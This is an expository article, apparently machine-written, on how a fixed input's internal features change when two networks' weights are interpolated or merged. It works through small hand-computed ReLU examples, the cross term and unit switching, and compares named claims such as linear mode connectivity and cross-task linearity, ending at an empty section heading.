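# Neural networks as functions of their weights: how a fixed input's features change when the weights are interpolated

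## A network as a function of its weights

An artificial neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable constants, called weights. It turns an input, such as a photograph, into an output, such as a score for each possible label, through a chain of simple arithmetic steps. A training algorithm sets the weights by repeatedly running the network on examples, measuring the error of its outputs with a single number, called the loss, and shifting every weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss. Most work on trained networks keeps the weights fixed and studies how the output depends on the input. One can instead fix a single input, change the weights, and track how the values inside the network change.

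The reverse view matters because engineers now build new networks by doing arithmetic on the weights of old ones. *Watch Where You Linearize* (Hidekel and Raviv, 2026) describes model merging as combining separately trained networks into one without joint training or the original data. The simplest method is to average the weights. Nothing in a network's design guarantees that this will produce anything useful, yet for some pairs of networks, the values inside the averaged network on a given input are close to the average of the values inside the two originals.

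### A network with twelve weights

A network small enough to write out in full has all the parts that matter. Its input is a two-pixel image with brightnesses x₁ and x₂, and its task is to tell whether the left or the right pixel is brighter. The first layer has two units. Each unit multiplies the two brightnesses by its own weights, adds the products, and adds one further weight, the bias. The sum is the unit's pre-activation. The unit then applies an activation function, here the ReLU (rectified linear unit), which keeps positive numbers as they are and replaces negative ones with zero. The result is the unit's feature value. The second layer applies the same multiplication and addition to the two feature values, but without the ReLU, to produce a score for "left" and a score for "right". The network's answer is the side with the higher score.

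With z for the pre-activations and h for the features, the whole calculation is:

z = W₁x + b₁,  h = ReLU(z),  scores = W₂h + b₂

W₁ and W₂ hold four numbers each, and b₁ and b₂ hold two each, which makes twelve weights. The weight vector θ is the list of all twelve. Suppose that after training, the first unit computes x₁ − x₂, the second computes x₂ − x₁, all the biases are zero, and the second layer copies each feature value to its own score. For the image (0.9, 0.2) the pre-activations are 0.7 and −0.7, the features are (0.7, 0), and the answer is "left".

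Larger networks follow the same pattern. The baseline in *Flat oceans* (Lanzillotta and Hofmann, 2026) is a classifier of handwritten digits with 256 inputs, three ReLU layers of 128 units each and ten output scores. It has 67,210 weights, which is still small by present standards. Each layer's features form a vector with one entry per unit. *From Horner's rule to neural networks* (2026) attributes the strength of neural networks to these features because training adapts them through the weights, whereas the powers of x in a polynomial are fixed in advance.

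Networks are often pretrained on a large, general dataset and then fine-tuned, which means that training continues from the pretrained weights on a narrower task. Two copies of the two-pixel network could start from the same weights and be fine-tuned separately, one on images from a dim camera and the other on images from a camera whose left pixel always reads too high. They would keep the same architecture (the same layers, with the same number of units) but end with different weights. Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2024) studied this situation with real images in *On the Emergence of Cross-Task Linearity in Pretraining-Finetuning Paradigm*. In one set-up, they pretrained a network on five classes from CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in a hundred classes, and fine-tuned copies on other sets of five classes. A copy's task vector, usually written τ, is its fine-tuned weights minus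 the pretrained weights.

### Two readings of one formula

A network is usually written f(θ; x), where θ is the weights, x is the input, and f can stand for the final scores or the features of any one layer. We can hold either the weights or the input fixed.

When θ is fixed and x varies, the formula is the familiar classifier. The two-pixel network gives "left" for (0.9, 0.2) and "right" for (0.3, 0.8). This view suits questions about a trained network, such as which label an image gets, how far a pixel can change before the label flips, and how often the network mislabels new images.

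If we fix x and vary θ, the formula assigns a feature vector to every setting of the weights. For example, suppose the image stays at (0.9, 0.2) and the second unit's bias rises from 0 to 1. That unit's pre-activation rises from −0.7 to 0.3, so the first layer's features change from (0.7, 0) to (0.7, 0.3). This reading suits questions about altering a network, such as how a training step changes the way the network processes one image, which weight changes leave that processing the same, and what a merge will do.

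Alexandr and Montúfar (2025), in *Constraining the outputs of ReLU neural networks*, plot the output of a small three-layer network as a function of its input and, alongside, as a function of its weights. The output is piecewise linear in the input, so its graph is made of flat facets that meet at creases, and within each facet the same units stay active (above zero). It is piecewise polynomial in the weights, so the pieces between creases can curve.

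The second reading goes by several names. *Variational Principles and Machine Learning* (2026) uses "realisation map" for the rule that takes each θ to the function the network computes with those weights. *Grassmannian Geometry and Global Convergence of Variable Projection for Neural Networks* (2026) uses "feature map" for the rule that takes θ to the features of a fixed set of data points, which is exactly the second reading. Elsewhere, "feature map" often means the features themselves.

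Very different weights can give the same outputs on the same data. For example, swapping the two hidden units of the two-pixel network, together with their connections, changes θ but leaves every score the same. Lanzillotta and Hofmann looked for whole regions of weights that give the same outputs on a given dataset. In one ReLU network with layers of 64 units, they could typically move the weights about 300 times as far along the directions they had constructed as along a generic direction before the outputs changed noticeably. So the effect of changing the weights depends heavily on the direction of the change, and a finding about one direction may not hold for another.

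### Interpolating the weights

The direction of interest runs from one trained network to another. Take two networks of the same architecture, the endpoints A and B, with weights θ_A and θ_B. For a number α between 0 and 1, form

αθ_A + (1−α)θ_B

entry by entry. At α = 1 this is A, at α = 0 it is B, and at α = ½ every weight is the plain average of its two counterparts. Changing α moves the weights along the straight line between the endpoints, which is all that "weight interpolation" means, and the network at any point on the way is the merged network. If both endpoints come from the same pretrained weights θ₀, the same point is θ₀ + ατ_A + (1−α)τ_B, so interpolating between two fine-tuned networks amounts to adding a share of each task vector to their common starting point.

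People do this with large models too. *System 1&2 Synergy via Dynamic Model Interpolation* (2026) interpolates between an "Instruct" and a "Thinking" language model, and justifies this by arguing that the loss does not rise much on the line between them. But the loss is a single number computed from the final output, so it does not determine what happens in the earlier layers.

Zhou, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Going Beyond Linear Mode Connectivity*, turned to those layers. Run one input x through A, through B and through the merged network, and record the features of the same layer each time. That gives three vectors. Does the merged network's vector lie on the straight line between the other two, and at the matching point? In symbols, is it true, at least nearly, that

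f(αθ_A + (1−α)θ_B; x) = αf(θ_A; x) + (1−α)f(θ_B; x)?

The condition requires the features to be at the matching point on the line. If the weights have gone a quarter of the way from B to A, the features should have gone a quarter of the way too. Features that leave the line don't satisfy the equation, and neither do features that stay on it but get ahead of the weights or fall behind them.

### What "feature" and "linear" mean

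Both words have other uses close by, and it is easy to take a result about one for a result about the other.

In the equation above, a layer's features are its whole vector of values, so (0.7, 0) is a feature vector whether or not anyone can say what its entries stand for. Interpretability researchers, who study what goes on inside trained networks, usually mean something narrower. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) defines a feature as a geometric structure in a layer's activation space that both predicts the presence of some concept and has a causal bearing on it. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) lists four things the word can refer to within the field: a single neuron, a direction in activation space, an element of a dictionary learned by a separate network, and a node in a circuit.

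The narrower sense has its own linearity claim, the linear representation hypothesis. It holds that a direction in activation space can represent a concept, so that adding the direction to the activations pushes the model's behaviour towards the concept, and projecting the activations onto it measures how strongly the concept is present. Barez and colleagues distinguish a strong version, on which directions are the best representation for all concepts, from a weaker one that covers only some. They find support for the weaker version and substantial evidence that not every representation is linear. The hypothesis concerns a single network with fixed weights, and it neither implies nor follows from the claim that a fixed input's features change linearly as the weights are interpolated. For example, a network might arrange the days of the week in a circle, contrary to the strong version, and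 averaging its weights with those of a sibling network might still average their features. If it does, it also averages the projections of those features onto any fixed direction, because each projection is a weighted sum of the feature values.

A function g of the weights is linear if g(aθ + bθ′) = ag(θ) + bg(θ′) for all multipliers a and b, so doubling the weights doubles the result. An affine function is a linear function plus a constant, and it is guaranteed to satisfy this equation only when the multipliers add up to one, as α and 1−α do. For example, the conversion from Celsius to Fahrenheit is affine. Converting the average of two Celsius temperatures gives the average of their Fahrenheit values, but doubling 10 °C to 20 °C does not double the Fahrenheit value.

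In 2024, Zhou and colleagues conjectured that networks in the pretraining and fine-tuning setting work roughly as linear maps from parameter space to feature space. They expressed this with the equation above, for α between 0 and 1. The equation describes affine behaviour along a segment, which is a much weaker property than linearity. Even the two-pixel network is not linear in its weights, since doubling all twelve doubles the first layer's features but raises the winning score from 0.7 to 2.8.

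Networks are also not affine over the whole space of weights. An affine function has the same derivative everywhere, but Hidekel and Raviv found that the derivatives of real networks change substantially. They took image classifiers fine-tuned on one task, added a fifth of another task's vector, and used a derivative to predict the change in the output scores. With the derivative at the fine-tuned weights, the predicted and actual changes had an average cosine of 0.95, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated directions. With the derivative at the pretrained weights, the average was 0.12, so the response to the same addition had a nearly unrelated direction at the two points. This is compatible with the conjecture, because straight behaviour on the segment from A to B constrains the response only in the direction of that segment. But it means that a result for one pair of endpoints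 is little evidence about the rest of the space. Zhou and colleagues (2023) are about right that the features depend on the weights nonlinearly in general, but behave much like a linear map between the two endpoints.

### One layer is exactly linear

In one case the equation holds with no conditions at all. Keep the image at (0.9, 0.2). The first unit's pre-activation is 0.9w₁ + 0.2w₂ + b, where w₁, w₂ and b are that unit's weights. The pixels now serve as the constants and the weights as the variables, and the expression is linear in the full sense, because the bias is itself one of the weights. (As a function of the image, the same layer is only affine.) For a whole layer, therefore,

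(αW_A + (1−α)W_B)x + αb_A + (1−α)b_B = α(W_Ax + b_A) + (1−α)(W_Bx + b_B).

Perfect agreement in the first layer's pre-activations follows from algebra for any two sets of weights, including random ones, so it is not a discovery about trained networks.

An activation function is enough to break the rule. As the second unit's bias rises steadily from 0 to 1, its pre-activation also rises steadily, but the ReLU keeps its feature value at zero until the bias reaches 0.7. The feature value then starts to rise, so its path bends even though the weights follow a straight line. This happens only for units that are on in one network and off in the other. If a unit's pre-activation is positive at both endpoints, it stays positive between them and the ReLU changes nothing.

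A second layer also makes the output nonlinear in the weights, even without activation functions. Leaving out the biases, the output is W₂W₁x, so weights multiply weights. *Make Haste Slowly* (2025) explains that a stack of purely linear layers can still represent only linear functions of the input. But the extra layer changes how the output depends on the weights, which makes the training problem non-convex and dramatically changes the course of learning. For ReLU networks, Alexandr and Montúfar show that as long as no unit switches on or off, the output of a network with L layers is a polynomial of degree L in the weights, with no single weight raised to a power above one. The output then changes linearly if only one layer's weights are interpolated, but it can curve when every layer's weights are interpolated at once.

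Measurement is needed to tell which of the two effects is larger. Lanzillotta and Hofmann split the response to a change of weights exactly into a first-order part, a part due to interactions between layers, and a remainder due to activation functions leaving their original slopes. In their digit classifiers, interactions between layers made up most of the nonlinear response at every stage of training. But their main comparison used changes of about one per cent in each layer. Two trained networks can differ by much more than that, enough for many units to switch.

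## Two small networks averaged by hand

Interactions between layers and switching units both show up in a network of eight weights, small enough to check every number with a pencil. The network takes a two-pixel image, as before, but it has no biases, and it applies the ReLU after both of its layers. Its pretrained weights are

W₁ = [[1, 0], [0, 1]],  W₂ = [[1, 1], [1, −1]]

where each inner bracket holds the weights of one unit. The first layer simply passes the two brightnesses on. In the second layer, one unit adds them (the sum unit) and the other subtracts the right from the left (the difference unit). The ReLU keeps the difference unit at zero whenever the right pixel is brighter.

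Fine-tuning on task A raises two weights from 1 to 1.2, both on the route from the left pixel to the sum unit. Fine-tuning on task B does the same for the right pixel:

A: W₁ = [[1.2, 0], [0, 1]],  W₂ = [[1.2, 1], [1, −1]]

B: W₁ = [[1, 0], [0, 1.2]],  W₂ = [[1, 1.2], [1, −1]]

At α = ½ the merged network has the plain averages:

merged: W₁ = [[1.1, 0], [0, 1.1]],  W₂ = [[1.1, 1.1], [1, −1]]

### One image passes and another fails

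For the image x = (2, 1), with brightness in arbitrary units, network A's first layer gives (2.4, 1). Its sum unit computes 1.2 × 2.4 + 1 = 3.88 and its difference unit 2.4 − 1 = 1.4. Network B's first layer gives (2, 1.2), so its sum unit computes 2 + 1.2 × 1.2 = 3.44 and its difference unit 2 − 1.2 = 0.8. Averaging the two networks' features gives (3.66, 1.1). The merged network's first layer gives (2.2, 1.1), so its sum unit computes 1.1 × (2.2 + 1.1) = 3.63 and its difference unit 2.2 − 1.1 = 1.1.

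The merged network's features match the average exactly in one unit and differ from it by 0.03 in the other. The endpoints' features differ by 0.44 and 0.6 in the two units, a distance of √(0.44² + 0.6²) = 0.744, so the normalised gap is 0.03 / 0.744, or about 4%.

Now change the image to (1, 1) and leave all the weights alone.

| | First layer, x = (2, 1) | Second layer, x = (2, 1) | First layer, x = (1, 1) | Second layer, x = (1, 1) |
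|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network A | (2.4, 1) | (3.88, 1.4) | (1.2, 1) | (2.44, 0.2) |
| Network B | (2, 1.2) | (3.44, 0.8) | (1, 1.2) | (2.44, 0) |
| Averaged features | (2.2, 1.1) | (3.66, 1.1) | (1.1, 1.1) | (2.44, 0.1) |
| Merged network | (2.2, 1.1) | (3.63, 1.1) | (1.1, 1.1) | (2.42, 0) |

The gap is now (−0.02, −0.1), with length 0.102. The endpoints are only 0.2 apart, so the normalised gap is about 51%. That is a clear failure, because at α = ½ each endpoint is itself exactly 50% of the endpoint distance away from the average. Someone who ignored the merged network and used B's features as the estimate would have come slightly closer. (The cosine between the merged and averaged features is still above 0.999, so a different score would have let this failure through.)

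Averaging these two networks thus works for one image and fails for another, so whether they can be averaged depends on the inputs.

### The cross term

The merged network's sum unit falls below the average of A's and B's on both images, by 0.03 and 0.02. The left pixel reaches this unit through two weights, so its effect depends on their product. The product is 1.2 × 1.2 = 1.44 in A and 1 in B, which average to 1.22, but it is only 1.1 × 1.1 = 1.21 in the merged network. The same 0.01 difference applies to the right pixel, so the total shortfall is 0.01 times the image's total brightness. The ReLU doesn't contribute to it, because no unit switches between on and off here.

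The general formula takes a few lines. Let W_A and W_B be the weights of one layer in the two networks, and let h_A and h_B be the features that come in from the layer below. Suppose that the incoming features average exactly, so that the merged network's layer receives αh_A + (1−α)h_B. Its pre-activations are then

(αW_A + (1−α)W_B)(αh_A + (1−α)h_B) = α²W_Ah_A + (1−α)²W_Bh_B + α(1−α)(W_Ah_B + W_Bh_A).

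Subtract the averaged pre-activations, αW_Ah_A + (1−α)W_Bh_B. Since α² − α = −α(1−α), and (1−α)² − (1−α) is also −α(1−α), every remaining term carries the same factor:

−α(1−α)(W_Ah_A + W_Bh_B − W_Ah_B − W_Bh_A) = −α(1−α)(W_A − W_B)(h_A − h_B).

Biases do not appear in this cross term because they average exactly and cancel in the subtraction. The formula is exact whenever the incoming features average exactly. They do in this example because all the first-layer pre-activations are positive, so the first layer is linear in its weights on both images.

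We can check this against the table. The second-layer weights differ by [[0.2, −0.2], [0, 0]], and on the image (2, 1) the incoming features differ by (0.4, −0.2). For the sum unit, the product of these differences is 0.2 × 0.4 + (−0.2) × (−0.2) = 0.12, and multiplying by −1/4 gives a cross term of −0.03. On (1, 1), the features differ by (0.2, −0.2), so the product is 0.08 and the cross term is −0.02. Both cross terms match the table. The difference unit has no cross term on either image because fine-tuning left its weights the same in both networks.

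The factor α(1−α) makes the error largest halfway and zero at the ends. At α = ¼ the factor is 3/16, compared with ¼ at the midpoint, so the formula gives an error of −0.0225 for the sum unit on (2, 1). The merged network outputs 1.05 × 2.1 + 1.15 × 1.15 = 3.5275, which is 0.0225 below the weighted average of 3.55.

A cross term appears only when the two networks differ in both their weights and their incoming features, and the product of these differences, (W_A − W_B)(h_A − h_B), is not zero. In 2023, Zhou and colleagues called the case where this product is zero in every layer "commutativity", because the two networks could then exchange their incoming features without changing the sum of their pre-activations. Commutativity is one of the two conditions in their theorem on why features average.

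If the two networks differ in only one layer, no cross term arises, because that layer receives the same features in both networks and every layer above it has the same weights. Adilova, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2023), in *Layer-wise Linear Mode Connectivity*, used this fact to prove that the squared loss of a purely linear network is convex when only one layer is interpolated. They then trained pairs of ResNet18 image classifiers on CIFAR-10. Averaging all the layers raised the loss well above that of the endpoints, but averaging any single layer did not. This fits the formula, although the loss cannot confirm what happened to the features, and these networks have ReLUs as well as linear layers.

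The cross term can be positive or negative. If A had instead raised only the first weight on the left pixel's route and B only the second, each product would be 1.2, and the merged product would be higher than either, at 1.21. This overshoot can be large even when the two networks compute the same function. Adilova and colleagues use a network with two weights and the loss (1 − w₁w₂)². The settings (2, ½) and (½, 2) both have a product of 1 and zero loss, but their midpoint has a product of 1.25 × 1.25 = 1.5625.

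Transformers, the architecture behind most language models, contain products of this kind inside a single layer. Their attention scores, which set how much each position in a text draws on the others, depend on two weight matrices (query and key) only through their product. In *Training-Free Transformer Merging via Sequential Local Operator Alignment*, Maurya, Lin and colleagues (2026) multiply one matrix by a number c and divide the other by it, which leaves the scores unchanged. But averaging each original matrix with its rescaled version multiplies the scores by (1 + c)(1 + 1/c)/4, which is 1.5625 for c = 4 and grows without limit as c increases. Because the endpoints have identical scores, the distance between them is zero and the normalised gap has no finite value.

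Fine-tuned networks give some idea of how much this matters in practice. In low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a form of fine-tuning, the change to each weight matrix is stored as a product of two thin matrices. Averaging the thin matrices separately for two tasks gives each task's own update a weight of ¼ instead of ½, and the other half of the total weight goes to mismatched pairs, with one factor from each task. *Decouple and Orthogonalize* (2025) attributes an average drop in performance, typically of more than 10%, to the mismatched pairs. But part of that drop comes from shrinking the tasks' own updates, as *Mostly Reading* (2026) points out. When those updates are restored to a weight of ½, the mismatched pairs still lower performance by about ten percentage points on eight image tasks. For adapters trained on documents, though, the same paper found that merging the factors did about as well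 as merging the whole updates, and sometimes a little better. That comparison is imperfect because the whole-update method had to truncate its result to keep the adapter the same size. Still, the results suggest that mismatched pairs reduce performance substantially in some settings and very little in others.

### Units that switch

The larger error on (1, 1) comes from the difference unit. Its pre-activation is 0.2 in A and −0.2 in B, so in the merged network it is the average, 0. The ReLU turns B's −0.2 into 0, so the unit's features in A and B average to 0.1, while its feature in the merged network is 0.

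Suppose a unit has pre-activation a in network A and b in network B, and the merged network's pre-activation is exactly αa + (1−α)b. There are three cases.

- If neither a nor b is negative, the ReLU changes nothing and the feature averages exactly.
- If neither is positive, the feature is zero everywhere, which also averages exactly.
- If a is positive and b negative, the averaged feature is αa. The merged feature is αa − (1−α)|b|, or zero if that is negative. The merged network therefore falls short by αa or by (1−α)|b|, whichever is smaller.

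The shortfall in the last case is positive at every α strictly between 0 and 1, so a ReLU unit averages for every α only if its two pre-activations do not have opposite signs. At α = ½ the shortfall is half the smaller of the two magnitudes, or 0.1 for the difference unit on (1, 1). Zhou and colleagues call the requirement that the ReLU average in this way "weak additivity", and it is the other condition in their theorem.

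Unlike the cross term, this error has a fixed sign, because a switching unit always makes the merged feature too small. At α = ½ the error is at most half of the larger pre-activation's positive part, so it cannot exceed half the difference between the unit's two feature values. If switching were the only source of error in a layer, the normalised gap at the midpoint could not exceed 50%. On (1, 1), the difference unit reaches this limit, and the sum unit's cross term raises the total to 51%.

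On (2, 1), the difference unit has a pre-activation of 1.4 in A and 0.8 in B, so it stays on. For any image (x₁, x₂), its pre-activation is 1.2x₁ − x₂ in A and x₁ − 1.2x₂ in B. These have opposite signs when the ratio of left to right brightness is between 1/1.2 (about 0.83) and 1.2. If both brightnesses were drawn uniformly at random from the same range starting at zero, one image in six would fall in this band.

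The size of the error varies a lot within the band. On the input (1.15, 1), the difference unit has pre-activations of 0.38 and −0.05, so it switches, but the error is only half of 0.05, or 0.025. Together with a cross term of −0.0215 in the sum unit, this gives a normalised gap of 8.5%. Counting the units that switch would therefore often overstate the error, because a unit that only just crosses zero contributes little to it.

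### Halving the weight changes

Suppose fine-tuning had moved each weight from 1 to 1.1 instead of 1.2. On (2, 1), network A then gives (3.42, 1.2) and network B gives (3.21, 0.9), which average to (3.315, 1.05). In the merged network, the weights that were 1.1 are now 1.05, and the output is (3.3075, 1.05). The gap between this output and the average falls from 0.03 to 0.0075, a factor of four, while the endpoint distance falls from 0.744 to 0.366, a factor of about two.

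| Image | Change to each weight | Length of the gap | Endpoint distance | Normalised gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 1) | 0.2 | 0.0300 | 0.744 | 4.0% |
| (2, 1) | 0.1 | 0.0075 | 0.366 | 2.0% |
| (1.15, 1) | 0.2 | 0.0330 | 0.386 | 8.5% |
| (1.15, 1) | 0.1 | 0.0054 | 0.217 | 2.5% |
| (1, 1) | 0.2 | 0.1020 | 0.200 | 51% |
| (1, 1) | 0.1 | 0.0502 | 0.100 | 50% |

The factor of four follows from the formula. The cross term multiplies a difference in weights by a difference in features, and halving the changes halves both. A bound that Zhou and colleagues proved in 2024 has the same form. For a single smooth feature, the gap is at most

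α(1−α) · (λ_max / 2) · ‖θ_A − θ_B‖²

plus terms of higher order, where λ_max bounds how strongly the feature curves as the weights change, and ‖θ_A − θ_B‖ is the distance between the endpoints' weights. The sum unit makes a convenient test, since as long as nothing switches its value is exactly quadratic in the weights and the higher-order terms vanish. With the original changes the squared distance is 4 × 0.2² = 0.16. The curvature λ_max equals the length of the image vector, which is √5 for (2, 1). The bound comes to 0.045, against an actual gap of 0.03.

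The bound does not apply to a unit that switches, because the proof requires three derivatives and the ReLU has a corner at zero. In the last two rows of the table, halving the weight changes on (1, 1) halves both the switching error and the endpoint distance, so the normalised gap stays at about 50%, and it would do so however small the changes became.

This happens because (1, 1) puts the pretrained difference unit exactly at zero, so even the slightest change in the weights can make it positive or negative. Such inputs are rare. *Regime Change Hypothesis* (2026) proves that if no pre-activation is exactly zero for a given input, then small enough changes to the weights don't switch any unit on or off. In the example, the exceptions are the images whose two pixels are equally bright, which form a line with no area in the plane of all images.

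But "small enough" depends on the input. For the image (2, 1), the weights could change by up to 1 before the difference unit switched. For (1.15, 1) the limit is 0.15, which is why halving the changes from 0.2 to 0.1 cut its normalised gap by more than two thirds. Halving also narrows the band of images on which the unit switches, from one in six to one in eleven under the same random draw, but does not eliminate it. A network with thousands of units has thousands of such bands, and most inputs will probably fall into some of them.

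The weight changes in real networks are not always small enough for a first-order approximation, which treats the features as linear in the weight changes, to be accurate. *Change Partners at Every Layer* (2026) tested how well this approximation predicts what merging does to a network's output features. The prediction was closer for scaled-down changes, but at full size its error was of the same order as the change in the features.

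The gap need not be equally large. For the input (2, 1), a first-order prediction from the pretrained weights puts the sum unit at 3.8 for A, 3.4 for B and 3.6 for the merged network, against true values of 3.88, 3.44 and 3.63. The predictions satisfy the averaging equation exactly because they are linear in the weights, and their errors are 0.08, 0.04 and 0.03. The gap is the merged network's error minus the average of the other two, 0.03 − 0.06 = −0.03, so half of the endpoints' nonlinearity has cancelled.

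### How errors pass to the next layer

So far the incoming features have averaged exactly. A third layer would not have that advantage. Let g be the gap in the features that reach a layer, and let W_M = αW_A + (1−α)W_B be that layer's merged weights. The same expansion as before then gives the error in its pre-activations:

W_M g − α(1−α)(W_A − W_B)(h_A − h_B).

The layer transforms the error from the previous layer and adds a cross term. Its ReLU then adds a switching error for any unit whose pre-activations in the two networks have opposite signs. The ReLU can also remove an earlier error by setting a unit's output to zero.

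If both networks have the same third layer, with weights [[1, 1], [1, −1]], any gap in its features is inherited from the earlier layers. On (1, 1), with the original weight changes, A's features become (2.64, 2.24) and B's (2.44, 2.44), so the average is (2.54, 2.34). The merged network gives (2.42, 2.42). The third layer has turned the inherited gap of (−0.02, −0.1) into (−0.12, 0.08). In the first unit the two errors add up, and the merged value is below both A's and B's. The normalised gap is still 51%, because this matrix stretches every vector by the same factor, √2.

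With other weights, the inherited errors could cancel. A unit with weights (1, −0.2) would compute 2.40 in A, 2.44 in B and 2.42 in the merged network, which is exactly the average of A and B. A layer's features can therefore match the average even when the features below it don't. Fine-tuning the third layer adds the new cross term. If A had raised its first unit's second weight to 1.2 while B kept it at 1, the inherited error in that unit would be −0.02 − 1.1 × 0.1 = −0.13, and the cross term would bring the total to −0.14 by adding −0.01.

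Some merging methods correct for inherited errors as they merge each layer. RegMean, an older method, chooses each merged layer to reproduce the fine-tuned networks' outputs as closely as possible on sample inputs, but it takes those inputs from the fine-tuned networks. *RegMean++* (2025) takes them from the merged layers below, which supply the layer's inputs in the merged network. Maurya and colleagues do the same, and also treat the query and key matrices as one product.

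They compared the methods on an image transformer merged from twenty fine-tuned copies. At every block of layers, they measured how far the merged network's activations were from those of the copy fine-tuned for the task. The relative error grew with depth under every method. At its peak it was 2.08 times its starting value for RegMean, 1.87 for RegMean++ and at most 1.69 for their own method. These figures measure the distance to one endpoint, not to the averaged features, so they are not gaps. But they show that the merged layers' errors build up, and that correcting each layer for the errors in earlier layers slows the growth.

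In the image classifiers that Zhou and colleagues studied in 2023, the accumulated error mostly changed the length of the feature vector. Their theorem predicts that the merged and averaged features are equal, but the measured features fitted better when the researchers allowed a scaling factor between the two. They attributed this to small violations of both conditions adding up across the layers. In most cases the factor was close to 1.

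## Why averaging features is a strong claim

Agreement between merged and averaged features is more remarkable the more easily it could have failed. It also matters which kind of agreement a researcher tested. Several kinds have their own names, and evidence for a weak kind does not establish a strong one.

### The named claims

| Claim | What must hold for every α from 0 to 1 | Endpoints |
|---|---|---|
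| Linear mode connectivity | The merged network's error (or loss) ≈ the endpoints' error (or loss) | Same task, about equally good |
| Output averaging | Merged scores ≈ averaged scores, at the last layer only | Any |
| Layerwise linear feature connectivity | c × merged features = averaged features at every layer, for some c > 0 | Same task |
| Cross-task linearity | Merged features ≈ averaged features at every layer | Fine-tuned from one pretrained network on different tasks |

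Linear mode connectivity concerns performance alone. In 2023, Zhou and colleagues defined it by test error, while other papers use the loss and report a "loss barrier", the largest rise in the loss along the line between the endpoints. These papers differ in the baseline they subtract to measure the rise. *BUMP* (2026) subtracts the plain mean of the two endpoint losses, whereas Ito, Yamada and colleagues (2025), in *Do We Really Need Permutations?*, subtract the weighted mean at each α. If the endpoints have losses of 0.1 and 0.3 and the loss changes linearly between them, the first method gives a barrier of 0.1 and the second gives zero. The two methods agree when the endpoint losses are equal.

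Output averaging compares only the final scores. An ensemble runs both networks and averages their scores, so if output averaging holds, one merged network can replace an ensemble of two. Lanzillotta and Hofmann call the gap between the merged network's output and this average the "chord deviation". It does not measure the hidden layers, and as the third-layer example showed, a layer can match the average when the layer below does not.

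Layerwise linear feature connectivity extends the comparison to every layer but allows the merged features to differ in length from the averaged features, as long as they point in the same direction. The definition stacks the features of all inputs into one matrix, so the same scaling factor c must apply to the whole dataset. The usual test is looser because it computes a cosine for each input separately, and since a cosine ignores length, each input can have its own c.

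Cross-task linearity removes c, so both direction and length have to match, at least approximately, on the inputs of both tasks. If it holds exactly, it implies the two claims above it in the table. Linear mode connectivity is harder to place in this order because it requires endpoints that perform about equally well on one dataset. Networks fine-tuned on different tasks usually don't, so Zhou and colleagues reported in 2024 that such networks can satisfy cross-task linearity without being linearly mode connected.

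### Averaged features limit the error

For endpoints with low error, feature connectivity does imply that the merged network has low error. Zhou and colleagues proved this in 2023 with a short argument about the last layer. Suppose a classifier gives each label a score and answers with the highest. Take an input that both endpoints label correctly, and let y be the correct label and k any other. Then A's score for y is above its score for k, and the same is true of B. Multiply A's inequality by α and B's by 1−α, and add them:

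αs_A(y) + (1−α)s_B(y) > αs_A(k) + (1−α)s_B(k).

The averaged scores also put y first. The merged scores are the averaged scores divided by a positive number, which doesn't change their order, so the merged network is right as well. It can go wrong only where at least one endpoint does, and therefore

error(merged) ≤ error(A) + error(B).

If each endpoint mislabels 300 of 10,000 images, or 3%, the merged network mislabels at most 600, or 6%. It mislabels all 600 only if the endpoints never fail on the same image and the merged network repeats every one of their mistakes. If both endpoints fail on the same 300 images, the merged network mislabels at most 3%.

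The merged network can also do better than both A and B. Suppose that for a picture of a cat, A's scores for cat, dog and fox are (4, 5, 0) and B's are (4, 0, 5). A picks dog and B picks fox, but the average, (4, 2.5, 2.5), correctly picks cat. So the argument gives an upper limit on the error and does not show that the error stays constant.

The limit is of little use when one endpoint is bad at the task. If B was fine-tuned on another task and mislabels 60% of A's images, the merged network may mislabel up to 63% of them. So averaged features alone don't guarantee a useful merge across tasks.

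In practice the agreement is only approximate, which weakens the guarantee a little further. If every merged score is within δ of the averaged score, the merged network still predicts the correct label wherever the averaged scores put that label ahead by more than 2δ. If the lead is smaller, the merged network can predict a wrong label.

In 2024, Zhou and colleagues proved a version for the loss under stronger assumptions. If the loss is convex in the scores, the endpoints have equal losses, and the merged scores exactly equal the averaged scores, then the merged network's loss is no higher than the endpoints' loss. The loss depends on the scaling factor. With two labels and scores of (2, 0), a correct answer has a cross-entropy loss (the usual loss for classifiers) of 0.13. Dividing both scores by eight leaves the answer the same but raises the loss to 0.58. Layerwise linear feature connectivity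 therefore limits the error rate but not the loss.

### A constant loss does not give averaged features

The converse is false, because the loss can be constant between two endpoints even if their features do not average. Given any two endpoints with constant loss between them, we can add a small side branch to each in which a positive input x passes through two weights in turn. The unit at the end of the branch has zero outgoing weights, so it does not affect later layers. With the weights from the earlier two-weight example, (2, ½) in A and (½, 2) in B, this unit's feature is x at both endpoints but 1.5625x at the midpoint. The branch does not change the outputs, so the loss is still constant, but the midpoint feature is over 50% larger than the average of the endpoint features.

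The loss does not determine the outputs either. Lanzillotta and Hofmann point out that under squared loss, the outputs with a given loss form a sphere around the targets. As α changes, the outputs could move along this sphere instead of along the chord between the endpoints. Under cross-entropy, adding the same number to every score for an input also leaves the loss unchanged.

Squared loss cannot stay exactly constant under output averaging unless the endpoints' outputs are identical. Suppose the target is (0, 0), A outputs (1, 0) and B outputs (0, 1), each with a squared loss of 1. Their average, (½, ½), has a loss of ½, so the loss dips at the midpoint. Constant loss and output averaging can both hold approximately when this dip is small, as it is when both endpoints' outputs are close to the targets.

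Ito and colleagues found a case of good accuracy with a different mixture of features in trained networks. They made networks much wider than usual, trained them separately from different random weights and averaged them directly. For fully connected digit classifiers at 16 times the base width, accuracy at the midpoint was only about half a percentage point below the endpoints' average. They explain this with a formula for the merged features at layer ℓ:

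α^ℓ f_A + (1−α)^ℓ f_B.

The powers arise because A's weights map B's features to nearly zero, and vice versa. The mixed products are therefore negligible, and each layer multiplies each network's own contribution by another factor of α or 1−α.

At α = ½, the two contributions are equal, so the features point in the same direction as the averaged features, but in the third layer they are only a quarter as long. At α = ¼, the third-layer factors are 1/64 and 27/64, so A supplies 1/28 of the mixture instead of the 1/4 it would supply under averaging. Layerwise linear feature connectivity would then hold at the midpoint and fail elsewhere, even if accuracy were high along the whole line. Ito and colleagues compared the features only at the midpoint, so the uneven mixture at other values of α is inferred from the formula and their checks of its conditions.

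### Depth works against straight lines

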